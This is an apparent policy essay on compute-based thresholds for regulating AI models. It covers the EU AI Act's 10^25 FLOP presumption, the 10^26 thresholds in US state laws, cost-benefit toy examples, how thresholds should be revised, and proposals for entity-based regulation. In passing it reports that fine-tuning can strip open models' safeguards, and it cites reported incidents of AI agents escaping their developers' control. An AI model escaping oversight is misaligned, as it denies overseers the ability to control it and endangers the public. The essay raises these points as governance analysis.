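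Distillation only partly explains this lag. Epoch AI also credits general progress in software for how quickly DeepSeek approached OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. The lag matters especially for open models because people can modify them freely. Ansari finds that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, so a regulator who discovers a dangerous open model after its release may be able to do little to control it.

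### What compute still predicts

Compute remains a good guide when developers use the same methods, as within a single family of models. Comparisons between companies are much less reliable. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 but used around a fifth of the training compute. GPT-5 was released a month after Grok 4, in the summer of 2025. Epoch AI also observes that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training compute.

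Newer models sometimes use less training compute than their predecessors. Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B but was better for most purposes when allowed to reason. It also cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. Reasoning doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the two models were about equally capable before post-training despite the difference in compute.

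The gap can be larger between models from different developers. Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and scored between 25 and 30 on the index in Scher's data. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model from September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated tenth of that compute, 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The comparison favours the newer model, because the index includes many tasks that few developers trained for in 2024 and sets no time limit for reasoning models. The compute estimates also mostly leave out post-training. But unless the uncounted training brought DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's total above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk applies to the older, weaker model and not to the newer one.

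## At what level should the threshold be set?

A threshold that is too low is over-inclusive (it covers models that pose little risk), and one that is too high is under-inclusive (it misses models that pose a lot of risk). A single threshold can make both errors at once, as the AI Act's probably does by covering Llama 3.1 405B and missing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Raising the threshold reduces the first error but increases the second, and lowering it does the reverse.

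How much harm each error does depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* reports that the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked in 2024 what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations. This is a serious objection to a cap but a weak one to Executive Order 14110, which would have let the developer train the model as long as it reported to the government.

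### Ten invented models

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator must choose between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 for a market of ten models. A model's expected harm is the damage it might do multiplied by the probability that it does, so a 1% chance of $4 billion in damage gives an expected harm of $40 million.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Expected harm | Threshold at 10^25 | Threshold at 10^26 |
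|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^24 | None | Rightly exempt | Rightly exempt |
| B | 6 × 10^24 | $40 million | Missed | Missed |
| C | 9 × 10^24 | None | Rightly exempt | Rightly exempt |
| D | 1.2 × 10^25 | None | Needlessly covered | Rightly exempt |
| E | 2 × 10^25 | None | Needlessly covered | Rightly exempt |
| F | 3 × 10^25 | None | Needlessly covered | Rightly exempt |
| G | 5 × 10^25 | $40 million | Rightly covered | Missed |
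| H | 8 × 10^25 | None | Needlessly covered | Rightly exempt |
| I | 2 × 10^26 | None | Needlessly covered | Needlessly covered |
| J | 6 × 10^26 | $200 million | Rightly covered | Rightly covered |

The lower threshold covers five harmless models and misses one dangerous one, while the higher threshold covers one harmless model and misses two dangerous ones. We can't choose between them just by counting errors, because the two kinds of error are not equally serious.

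Suppose the duty is a report, which costs $100,000 per model and prevents 5% of the expected harm because officials can ask questions early. Then suppose it is an audit, which costs $5 million per model and prevents 40%.

| Duty | Harm prevented minus cost, at 10^25 | Harm prevented minus cost, at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | $11.3 million | $9.8 million |
| Audit | $61 million | $70 million |

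Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 adds models D to H, of which only G is dangerous. If the policy requires a report on each model, the lower threshold is better, because five more reports cost $500,000 and prevent $2 million of harm. An audit is eight times as effective as a report but fifty times as expensive, so five more audits would cost $25 million and prevent only $16 million of harm, which makes the higher threshold better if the policy requires audits.

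The result for audits is sensitive to small changes in the estimated probabilities. If G had a 1.75% chance of causing the $4 billion in damage instead of 1%, auditing at 10^25 would be the better choice, and no regulator can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. The threshold also does not have to be a power of ten. At 4 × 10^25, the audits would cover G, H, I and J and yield $76 million, more than at either round number, but a regulator would have to know where the dangerous models fell on the compute scale to choose that threshold.

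A ban would prevent all the harm from the models it covered, but the public would also lose their value. Lowering a ban from 10^26 to 10^25 would prevent G's $40 million in harm and remove five models, which is worthwhile only if those models are worth less than $8 million each on average. Jack Clark (2024) estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* that the compute for one 10^25 FLOP run costs about $10.4 million. Developers would be unlikely to spend that much on models worth $8 million.

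Neither threshold covers B. In this small market, a threshold of 5 × 10^24 would cover B but also one more harmless model, C. A real market has far more small models than large ones, so each further step down in the threshold adds more harmless models than the last.

### Above, at or below the frontier

Regulators don't have a table of expected harms, so they tend to set a threshold by comparison with existing models. Heim and Koessler distinguish three positions for a threshold relative to the frontier, which they define here as the models trained with the most compute.

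A threshold above the frontier covers only models larger than any that exist. There are few such models, and they are the most important to include because they may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. But this threshold would miss any existing model that is already dangerous. A threshold at the frontier also covers today's largest models. It lets a government check developers' claims that their models are harmless, and makes sure that all of these developers run tests. A threshold below the frontier adds a margin of safety, but it burdens many companies whose models will turn out to be harmless, and the regulator has to read their reports too.

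In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations, with the other two bands ten times higher and ten times lower. Those numbers are now out of date. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the rate they reported, each band would be about 25 times higher by late 2026. But growth may have slowed, since Epoch AI observes that models have recently improved without much more training compute. If compute only doubled each year, the bands would be about five times higher.

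| Position | 2024 | Late 2026, at fourfold yearly growth | Late 2026, at twofold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 to 2.5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 |
| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 |

These figures are projections, and many developers keep their training compute secret. Still, both columns imply that 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws and in South Korea, is no longer above the frontier. It is at the frontier if growth was slow and below it if growth was fast. The EU's 10^25 was at the frontier in 2024. It is now either in the lowest band, which Heim and Koessler called a very cautious choice, or below all three bands.

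That doesn't prove that either threshold is too low, because a model's ability to help with a cyberattack does not shrink when a competitor trains a larger model. Heim and Koessler write that a threshold below the frontier could even become the right one if society adapts too slowly to what AI can do. But anyone who defends 10^25 today needs a different argument from the one that supported it in 2024.

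The right level also depends on the duty the threshold triggers. Heim and Koessler generally oppose letting compute alone decide which safeguards a developer must adopt, but they make an exception for thresholds so high that only a few well-resourced companies are affected. Their example is a rule requiring the largest compute providers to verify their customers' identities. Clark's cost estimates show why the level matters. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their peak speed, and added 50% for bugs and failed work, which gave $10.4 million for 10^25 FLOP and $104 million for 10^26. A $5 million audit would therefore add almost half to the computing bill at the lower threshold and about 5% at the higher one.

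### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

The EU's figure emerged at the end of the negotiations over the AI Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) bases its analysis on a leaked compromise text that the Spanish presidency of the Council circulated on 7 December 2023, one day before the political agreement. That text already contained the presumption at 10^25. The agreement also drew on a European Commission proposal that was not public.

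At a press conference a few days later, the Commission indicated that it had chosen the criterion to include important generative models, according to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*. It would not say which existing models met the criterion and left that assessment to the companies. The European Commission's later Q&A page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models and that reaching it costs tens of millions of euros. No published derivation shows why this purpose and cost lead to a threshold of 10^25 instead of, for example, 3 × 10^25.

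The drafters most likely wanted a round number just below the largest models of the day. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) objected that same December that the threshold was too high, because to his knowledge only GPT-4, possibly Gemini and perhaps one or two others exceeded it. Three months later Clark, by contrast, wrote that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, so the EU would end up regulating far more of them than it had expected. Clark's prediction has held up better. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months.

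Heim and Koessler note that the American executive order's drafters, by contrast, designed its thresholds to capture future models. According to ABC News, the drafters of such rules see them as an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from the next generation. The order does not explain how its thresholds were derived, as Hooker complained.

The fullest public defence of 10^26 came from Senator Wiener, after the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had attacked SB 1047. He wrote that the threshold excluded many models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. He added that existing public models had been tested for highly hazardous capabilities and that the bill would not cover them. This amounts to setting the threshold above the largest models that have passed the tests. That was a reasonable way to avoid needless testing in 2024, but it assumes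 that later models below the threshold will be as harmless as the ones already tested, and better algorithms make that less true every year.

### Room for later improvements

A regulator that sets a threshold from test results must also decide which version of the model to test. Heim and Koessler recommend testing the finished product, such as ChatGPT, instead of the pre-trained network, because people will use the finished product. Developers often improve a model after its release, so Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety margin of about a factor of ten.

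To calculate the margin, one expresses future improvements as the extra pre-training compute that would have had the same effect. If today's finished models become dangerous at D operations, and improvements still to come are worth m times more compute, the threshold should be:

threshold = D / m

With D at 10^26 and m at 10, the threshold is 10^25. With m at 5 it is 2 × 10^25, and with m at 20 it is 5 × 10^24. In the toy example, a tenfold improvement would make model F, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, perform like a model trained with 3 × 10^26.

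Heim and Koessler expected such gains to have a limit. They thought that later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling, and that some work better on larger models. This suggests that the ranking of models will stay much the same. But a fixed threshold depends on a model's absolute capability, so their argument limits how large the margin needs to be without removing the need for one. A factor of ten also looks less generous than it did in 2024, because the gain that Ho and Berg estimate from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests would use up the whole margin by itself.

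The margin adds little burden if developers only have to file a report. Under a cap the burden is heavy, because the law would forbid models that might become dangerous only through improvements nobody has yet made. A regulator could instead keep the higher threshold and require new tests whenever a developer substantially improves a model. But that would miss models that started below the threshold, and it works only while the developer controls the model. Once the parameters are public, anyone can improve the model without telling the regulator, so the case for a margin is stronger for open models.

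### A lower threshold for biology

Heim and Koessler would set a separate threshold for a specialised field only after asking whether more compute reliably makes the field's models riskier and how many developers could reach the threshold. They were unsure that Executive Order 14110's threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models passed either test.

Some biological models are specialised tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins. There is little evidence for scaling laws in these tools, and data quality matters much more for them than for general-purpose models. Others, such as ESM3, are language models trained on a lot of biological sequence data. A compute threshold could make more sense for these, but researchers have published little on how they scale either. Without a dependable link between compute and ability, a regulator has little reason to expect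 models above a threshold to be more dangerous than those below it.

Specialised tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. If that ratio were exact, the biological equivalent of the order's general threshold of 10^26 operations would be 10^24, so its actual biological threshold of 10^23 was ten times stricter than the ratio implies. At Clark's prices, 10^23 operations cost about $104,000, which many university laboratories could afford. According to Heim and Koessler, only one model had an estimated total compute above the biological threshold by July 2024, but a rule has to be workable for everyone who could train a model above its threshold.

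If 200 laboratories did, their reports would cost $20 million at the toy example's prices. Reports that prevented 5% of the harm would pay for themselves only if the expected harm from all those models exceeded $400 million, which is conceivable if one of the models could help to start a pandemic. An audit would cost each laboratory almost fifty times as much as its training run. The order required only reports, and anything stricter at 10^23 would have been hard to justify on the evidence of 2024.

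### One threshold or several

If a low threshold suits light duties and a high one suits heavy duties, a law can use both. In the toy example, the regulator could require reports from 10^25 and audits from 10^26. This prevents $82 million of harm at a cost of $10.5 million, a net benefit of $71.5 million, which is slightly better than audits at 10^26 alone. If the regulator learns from the reports that G is dangerous and may then order an audit of G, that one extra audit raises the net benefit to $80.5 million, so most of the lower threshold's value comes from what the regulator learns.

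The AI Act imposes duties in two steps. Providers of general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The systemic-risk duties begin at 10^25 FLOP. This second step adds more duties for providers of open models because, according to the European Commission's questions and answers, a free and open-source licence exempts them from supplying the technical documentation unless the model has systemic risk. The Commission also says it could introduce more thresholds.

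Another threshold could be set between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, where a model's training compute can increase a hundredfold without changing its provider's duties under the EU AI Act. One could also be set above 10^25, where the same articles apply to a model just over the line and to one trained with a hundred times as much compute. Heim and Koessler propose that the Act's codes of practice distinguish among models above 10^25 by their test results instead. That would follow risk more closely than another compute threshold, but give developers less certainty before training. Proposals to limit scaling also use more than one threshold. For example, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* combines a prohibited range with a monitored range below it.

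Using several small steps also weakens the incentive to stop just short of a threshold. If a $5 million audit begins at 10^26 operations, a developer planning 1.02 × 10^26 can avoid it by cutting its training compute by 2%, with almost no loss of quality. If some of the audit's requirements began at 3 × 10^25, the same cut would save less money. But each extra threshold is one more for developers to track and lawyers to dispute. Thresholds that are very close together also aren't useful. The Commission tolerates a 30% error, so two estimates for the same model could differ by a factor of almost two and put it on different steps.

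## How should a threshold be revised, and by whom?

A threshold that suits today's models will probably be too high or too low within a few years, depending on its purpose. Suppose the European Commission wants the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to keep covering models with the same capabilities as in 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is a low estimate, the threshold has to fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years. If the Commission instead wants the threshold to stay at the same fraction of the compute used in the largest training runs, and that compute grows fivefold a year, the threshold has to rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period.

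These two answers differ by a factor of 225. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and the largest runs grow by a factor of f, the gap after t years is:

(g × f)^t

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the lower answer for the threshold would be 10^23 FLOP. The Commission begins to regard a model as general-purpose at that same level, so practically every general-purpose model would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

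The two answers also affect different developers. A run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $390,000 in 2026, and a run of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $88 million. These estimates start from Heim and Koessler's 2024 rental price and assume that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years.

### Reasons to lower it and reasons to raise it

The case for lowering a threshold is that a dangerous ability is no less dangerous when it takes less compute to produce. But Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may also become better at coping. The same ability does less harm if hospitals repair their networks, or if a model that finds software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. The threshold could then fall more slowly than efficiency improves, stay where it is, or even rise. The upper limit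 isn't strict, however, because attackers may also become more numerous or more willing to use AI, and the threshold might then have to fall faster than efficiency improves.

One reason to raise a threshold is that regulators have learned more about which models are dangerous. Regulators cover many models because the models might be dangerous, so when tests show that models of a certain size are harmless, regulators can stop covering them. Heim and Koessler therefore expect a threshold that starts as a precaution to rise over time.

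Another reason to revise a threshold is the cost of regulation. Cheaper chips let more start-ups and universities train a model with 10^25 FLOP, without making such a model any more dangerous. Those developers then have to comply with the law, and the regulator has to read their reports. Raising the threshold spares both that work, though Heim and Koessler concede that society then accepts more risk. Better algorithms make this trade-off harder, since they make small training runs more dangerous and put dangerous models within reach of the developers who can least afford compliance.

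How a threshold should be revised depends on its purpose. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, distinguish between learning what new abilities are coming and covering every model that has a given ability. They prefer the first aim and would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Once an ability has spread to smaller models, they would rely on other rules and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold also covers many old models.

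Scher's comparison of two Qwen models illustrates the difficulty. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula. Its better successor took about a tenth as much, so a threshold of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP would cover the older model but miss the newer one. Erben and colleagues mention that a lower threshold might need a second condition based on when the developer built the model. That would work here, but the law would have to specify a date as well as a compute threshold.

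Tying a threshold to the largest training runs is reasonable, but it works only while the best models also use the most compute. In 2025 Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, though they acknowledged that the measurements were very uncertain. The assumption looks weaker now that Epoch AI puts efficiency gains at about tenfold a year and reports that models have improved without much more training compute. If the largest runs stopped growing, the threshold would stop moving while the models below it kept improving.

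Erben and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which developers keep reusing the same pre-trained models and improve them with post-training that uses little compute. Compute thresholds would then fail completely, because a regulator would have to lower them so far that they covered huge numbers of harmless models. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025. Developers have since moved in that direction by shifting towards post-training, but the developers of leading models still do very large training runs.

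### How many models a fixed threshold covers

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates what happens if nobody revises the threshold. They started with 296 models in Epoch AI's database of notable models that were released from 2017 to 2023. They projected that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3. They then assigned 40% of this total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

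They then divided the training compute among models. They assumed that the year's largest model would take between 5% and 50% of it, as in most earlier years. They also assumed that models in each size class would together receive about ten times as much compute as those in the class ten times smaller, as in the past. Within each class, they drew models at random until the compute ran out. The medians and 90% ranges below come from 1,000 runs of the simulation.

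| Year | All models above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | All models above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table exaggerates the advantage of the last column, which looks attractive to a regulator with a fixed number of staff. The columns for fixed thresholds count every model ever released, including those no longer in use, whereas the last column counts only the year's new models. If only new models are counted for the fixed thresholds too, the medians imply 22 above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. That is still more than double in three years, but a much smaller contrast than 165 against 15.

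The steadiness also results partly from the assumptions. If each class of larger models gets ten times as much compute as the one below, every class contains roughly the same number of models. The number in the top class then depends on the largest model's share of compute, not on the total, and Kumar and Manning drew that share from the same range every year. The historical record gives some independent support. Their database contains 7, 19, 16 and 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest for 2020 to 2023, with no clear upward trend.

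The forecast for fixed thresholds was close to early counts. The simulation gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, compared with Epoch AI's count of 24. In April 2025 Epoch AI raised its count to 30, after six new models in two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of the year, above the median forecast of 45 but within the forecast's range. Epoch AI counts publicly available models, some of which may never be offered in the EU, while companies that heavily modify models could add to the number the law covers.

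If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, the median forecast for the number of models above it at the end of 2026 would fall from 77 to 24, but by the end of 2028 it would be back up to 81. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore offset only about two years of growth, and even 24 models is slightly more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to select.

### Leaving it to the legislature

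California, New York and Illinois wrote the 10^26 threshold into statute, so only their legislatures can change it. California's SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to recommend, every year from 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The legislature may ignore the recommendation.

This arrangement protects companies from an agency that wants to extend its own powers. How much risk to accept is also a political question, which is a good argument for leaving it to elected politicians. But a legislature may have no time for a technical amendment, or may reopen the rest of the law once it starts amending. Annual advice keeps legislators informed but doesn't make them act, so a department could report five years in a row that the number is out of date without anything changing.

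American banking law went through a revision of this kind. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision, including stress tests, on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Critics soon complained that the threshold covered regional banks whose failure would not endanger the financial system. In May 2018, eight years after setting the general threshold, Congress raised it fivefold to $250 billion. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it increases by as much in one year as the banking threshold did in eight.

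The 2018 law allowed the Federal Reserve to keep applying stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 the Fed relaxed many of them. Silicon Valley Bank, which had a little over $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Fed's own review concluded that the lower standards and a less assertive approach after 2018 had impeded supervision. It also attributed the failure to the managers' poor handling of interest-rate risk, so the old threshold might not have prevented it. The case still illustrates the risk of raising a threshold and leaving everything below it to a regulator's discretion, since the regulator may not use its power.

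### Letting a regulator decide

Legislators can instead write a starting number into the law and let an agency change it. Executive Order 14110 took this approach, directing the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis". The AI Act gives the power to the Commission, but Article 97 allows the European Parliament or the member states in the Council to veto a delegated act within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. An act that the Commission adopted in December 2026 would therefore normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest. Three months is a long wait for a company ready to start a training run, though much shorter than eight years.

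Arnold and Bernardo fear that an agency might overreach, for example by using a law about extreme risks to control ordinary chatbots. They suggest a purpose clause under which updates could cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a named risk. They also want the law to specify which data the agency must consider, give companies notice and a chance to comment, and provide enough staff for urgent updates between reviews.

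A purpose clause can restrain the agency and also settle whether the threshold should go up or down. A regulator told to cover "the most advanced models" has to raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, while one told to cover every model that substantially increases the risk of a pandemic may have to lower it. Arnold and Bernardo's example joins the two aims with "or", so an agency that followed it would sometimes have reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it.

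### Reviewing it on a schedule

A fixed timetable makes delegation more predictable. Heim and Koessler thought the US government should examine its thresholds at least every couple of months. Erben and colleagues recommend a review every six months that considers how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient.

A regulator that reviews a threshold only at intervals has to choose one that will work until the next review. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so a threshold meant to keep covering the same number of new models would have to anticipate that growth. Erben and colleagues also suggest publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds, because a large training run typically takes two to six months and developers need to plan ahead.

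Suppose a company starts a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP under a threshold of 10^26, and the regulator lowers the threshold to 5 × 10^25 halfway through. The company must then meet security and testing requirements it did not budget for. The regulator could exempt runs that had already started, but developers who expected the change would then hurry to start before the review. Erben and colleagues expect developers to time their work around reviews in any case, and to reveal or withhold information to influence the result.

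They end up favouring continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would build up knowledge that an occasional committee lacks and could react to a sudden breakthrough. The disadvantage is that developers may learn of a change at any time. A law can combine this with scheduled reviews, for example by requiring a minimum period between changes but letting the body call an early review in an emergency. That seems the best compromise, provided the body must publish its reasons whether it changes the threshold or keeps it.

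### Letting a formula move it

A law could also make the threshold adjust automatically by setting it at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model to date. Heim and Koessler discuss this option, as do Erben and colleagues. The threshold would rise as training runs grow and, if Kumar and Manning are right, the regulator would have a fairly steady number of new models to examine.

If the threshold is a tenth of the compute used to train the largest known model, a competitor's training run can change a company's duties. Suppose the largest known model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25 and a planned run of 8 × 10^25 is covered. If a rival then announces a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the planned run is exempt. Many developers keep their compute secret, so somebody has to decide which announcements and estimates count. A leading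 company could exempt some of its smaller models by exaggerating the compute used for its largest, though the largest would still be covered. Requiring audited figures would reduce this problem.

Lowering a threshold by formula is much harder because nobody can measure efficiency gains well enough. Published estimates include rates of twofold and sixtyfold a year. Over two years, the first would lower a threshold of 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^24, and the second would lower it to 2.8 × 10^21. A formula can therefore keep a threshold in line with the largest training runs, but it can't hold it at a constant level of capability.

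The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, an export rule that has since been rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 operations but exempted open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The level at which the rule controlled closed models would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved.

This made sense for an export control. If a foreign government can download a model for free, there is little point in stopping it from obtaining a weaker one. Nor would regulators have had to forecast efficiency to set the limit, since better algorithms would have affected it by improving the open models. But someone would have had to judge which of two models was more powerful, and a foreign developer could have loosened an American control by publishing a strong model.

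The same formula would work poorly in a safety law. If somebody publishes a model that can help make a weapon, other companies' models with the same ability are still dangerous, and a regulator may have more reason to watch them. The government abandoned the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody learned how it would work in practice.

### The EU's unfinished review

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission has a statutory duty under Article 51 to amend the threshold when necessary. But the Act sets no deadline and does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

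Heim and Koessler criticise the article's examples of reasons to act. They suspect that it mentions more efficient hardware because of a misunderstanding, since hardware affects how many developers can reach the threshold but not what a model above it can do. The article also leaves out two developments they consider crucial: better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in society's ability to cope.

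The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities nevertheless favours raising the threshold, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. Suppose a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of ten, and every developer adopts it. A company that wants to match the best model still needs about as much compute as the leader uses, because the leader has the new algorithm too. Efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold only if followers can match the leader with much less compute, as sometimes happens. Heim and Koessler also read the definition as referring to a changing group of models and conclude that the threshold would have to change with it.

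The duty is hard to enforce because it has no deadline. In 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to adopt criteria for chemicals that disrupt hormones, but that legislation set a deadline of 13 December 2013. A government bringing a similar case about Article 51 would first have to prove that an amendment had become necessary.

Calls for a higher threshold became prominent in July 2025, just before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reports that the independent experts who helped draft the risk-related parts of the EU's code of practice urged the Commission to raise the threshold. The code's chairs suggested 10^26, according to a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

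Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had also pressed for a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission planned to brief the member states at a meeting on 18 September. It preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider simplification of digital rules, which may explain why the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left Article 51 unchanged.

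In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published the study by Erben and colleagues, which also recommends 10^26. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on as many models as they can evaluate thoroughly. The study gives its authors' opinion, not the Commission's position. Their strongest argument is about capacity, since a regulator with too many models may examine all of them superficially. But the Commission could also add capacity by hiring more staff, and the code's drafters asked for a dramatic increase in the AI Office's staff along with the higher threshold.

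The Commission listed the review among its 2026 priorities in an internal note from early February, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). An act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models was at the top of the list, and work on the criteria for systemic risk ranked lower. In April 2026 Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

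The European Commission began enforcing the rules before it had settled the compute threshold. The AI Office's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned the safety and security of models, and their recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced ones. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. In late November, the Commission's online version of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25, and the Commission had apparently not announced a replacement.

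The delay has some safety benefit, because the presumption still covers models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP while the Commission learns more about them. It is harder on companies, which must plan for duties that may soon disappear. A company that expects a higher threshold also has a reason to postpone spending on compliance.

If the Commission raises the threshold to 10^26, it will depend more on its power to designate smaller models. Another study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining benchmark results into a measure that could identify models with high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 allows the Commission to add benchmarks by delegated act. But the Commission has put off the criteria for systemic risk, which would help it decide which models to designate. A threshold of 10^26 would release Llama 3.1 405B from the presumption.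 It would also leave out DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a stronger model that the presumption probably doesn't cover today either.

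## Should the rule apply to models or to companies?

A law could cover a company based on how much it spends on AI instead of the compute behind each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want the law to select developers by a feature of the company, and then to regulate how the company behaves as well as what its models can do.

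American law regulates many banks and insurers at the level of the company. Their products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Drug law starts with the product, because a medicine takes years to develop and little the manufacturer does later can make pills already on the shelf more harmful. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking, since a widely used AI system constantly faces new kinds of attack and its developer has to keep monitoring it.

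### Risks outside the model

A developer can endanger the public without training an unusually large model. It may guard a powerful algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds advanced models. It may hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent this. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about how a developer handles its models don't address these failures.

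Some risks come from a combination of systems. A company might own one model that can act on its own but knows nothing secret about biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Together they may be more dangerous than either model alone. When a company uses a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, the risk also depends partly on the staff and software around it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, from October 2026, mentions recent security incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, so the worry about risks inside companies is less hypothetical than it was in 2025.

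Placing duties on companies also avoids having to define when a modified model counts as new, which a law must do if it requires a disclosure for every new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found, and whenever it makes a decision likely to increase abilities or risks substantially, whether or not it calls the result a new model.

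But these are mostly arguments about what a law should require, and a law can impose such duties while still using compute to decide which companies it covers. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months after the paper appeared, does roughly that, since the large developers it covers must report on the risks of internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible step towards a fully entity-based law. To argue against compute as the trigger, they therefore have to show that it is a poor measure.

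### One billion dollars a year

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Only work aimed at broadly capable models counts, so building a bank's fraud detector would not count. Lawmakers could choose a different sum, count only spending on compute, or combine several conditions.

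Ball and Ramakrishnan give OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, as an example of what a compute threshold misses. It outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. They also expect compute to become harder to count. If a model keeps learning while people use it, lawmakers must decide whether all that use counts as training. Lawmakers must also decide whether a new model trained below the threshold is covered if it uses a better design that a covered model discovered. States might answer these questions differently, and regulators might have to investigate training practices in detail without making anyone safer.

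Proponents of a spending threshold argue that legislators without technical training can understand what companies spend more easily than how engineers train models. They add that small companies would have no duties, and officials could concentrate on a few large ones. They also expect that lawmakers would need to change the threshold less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

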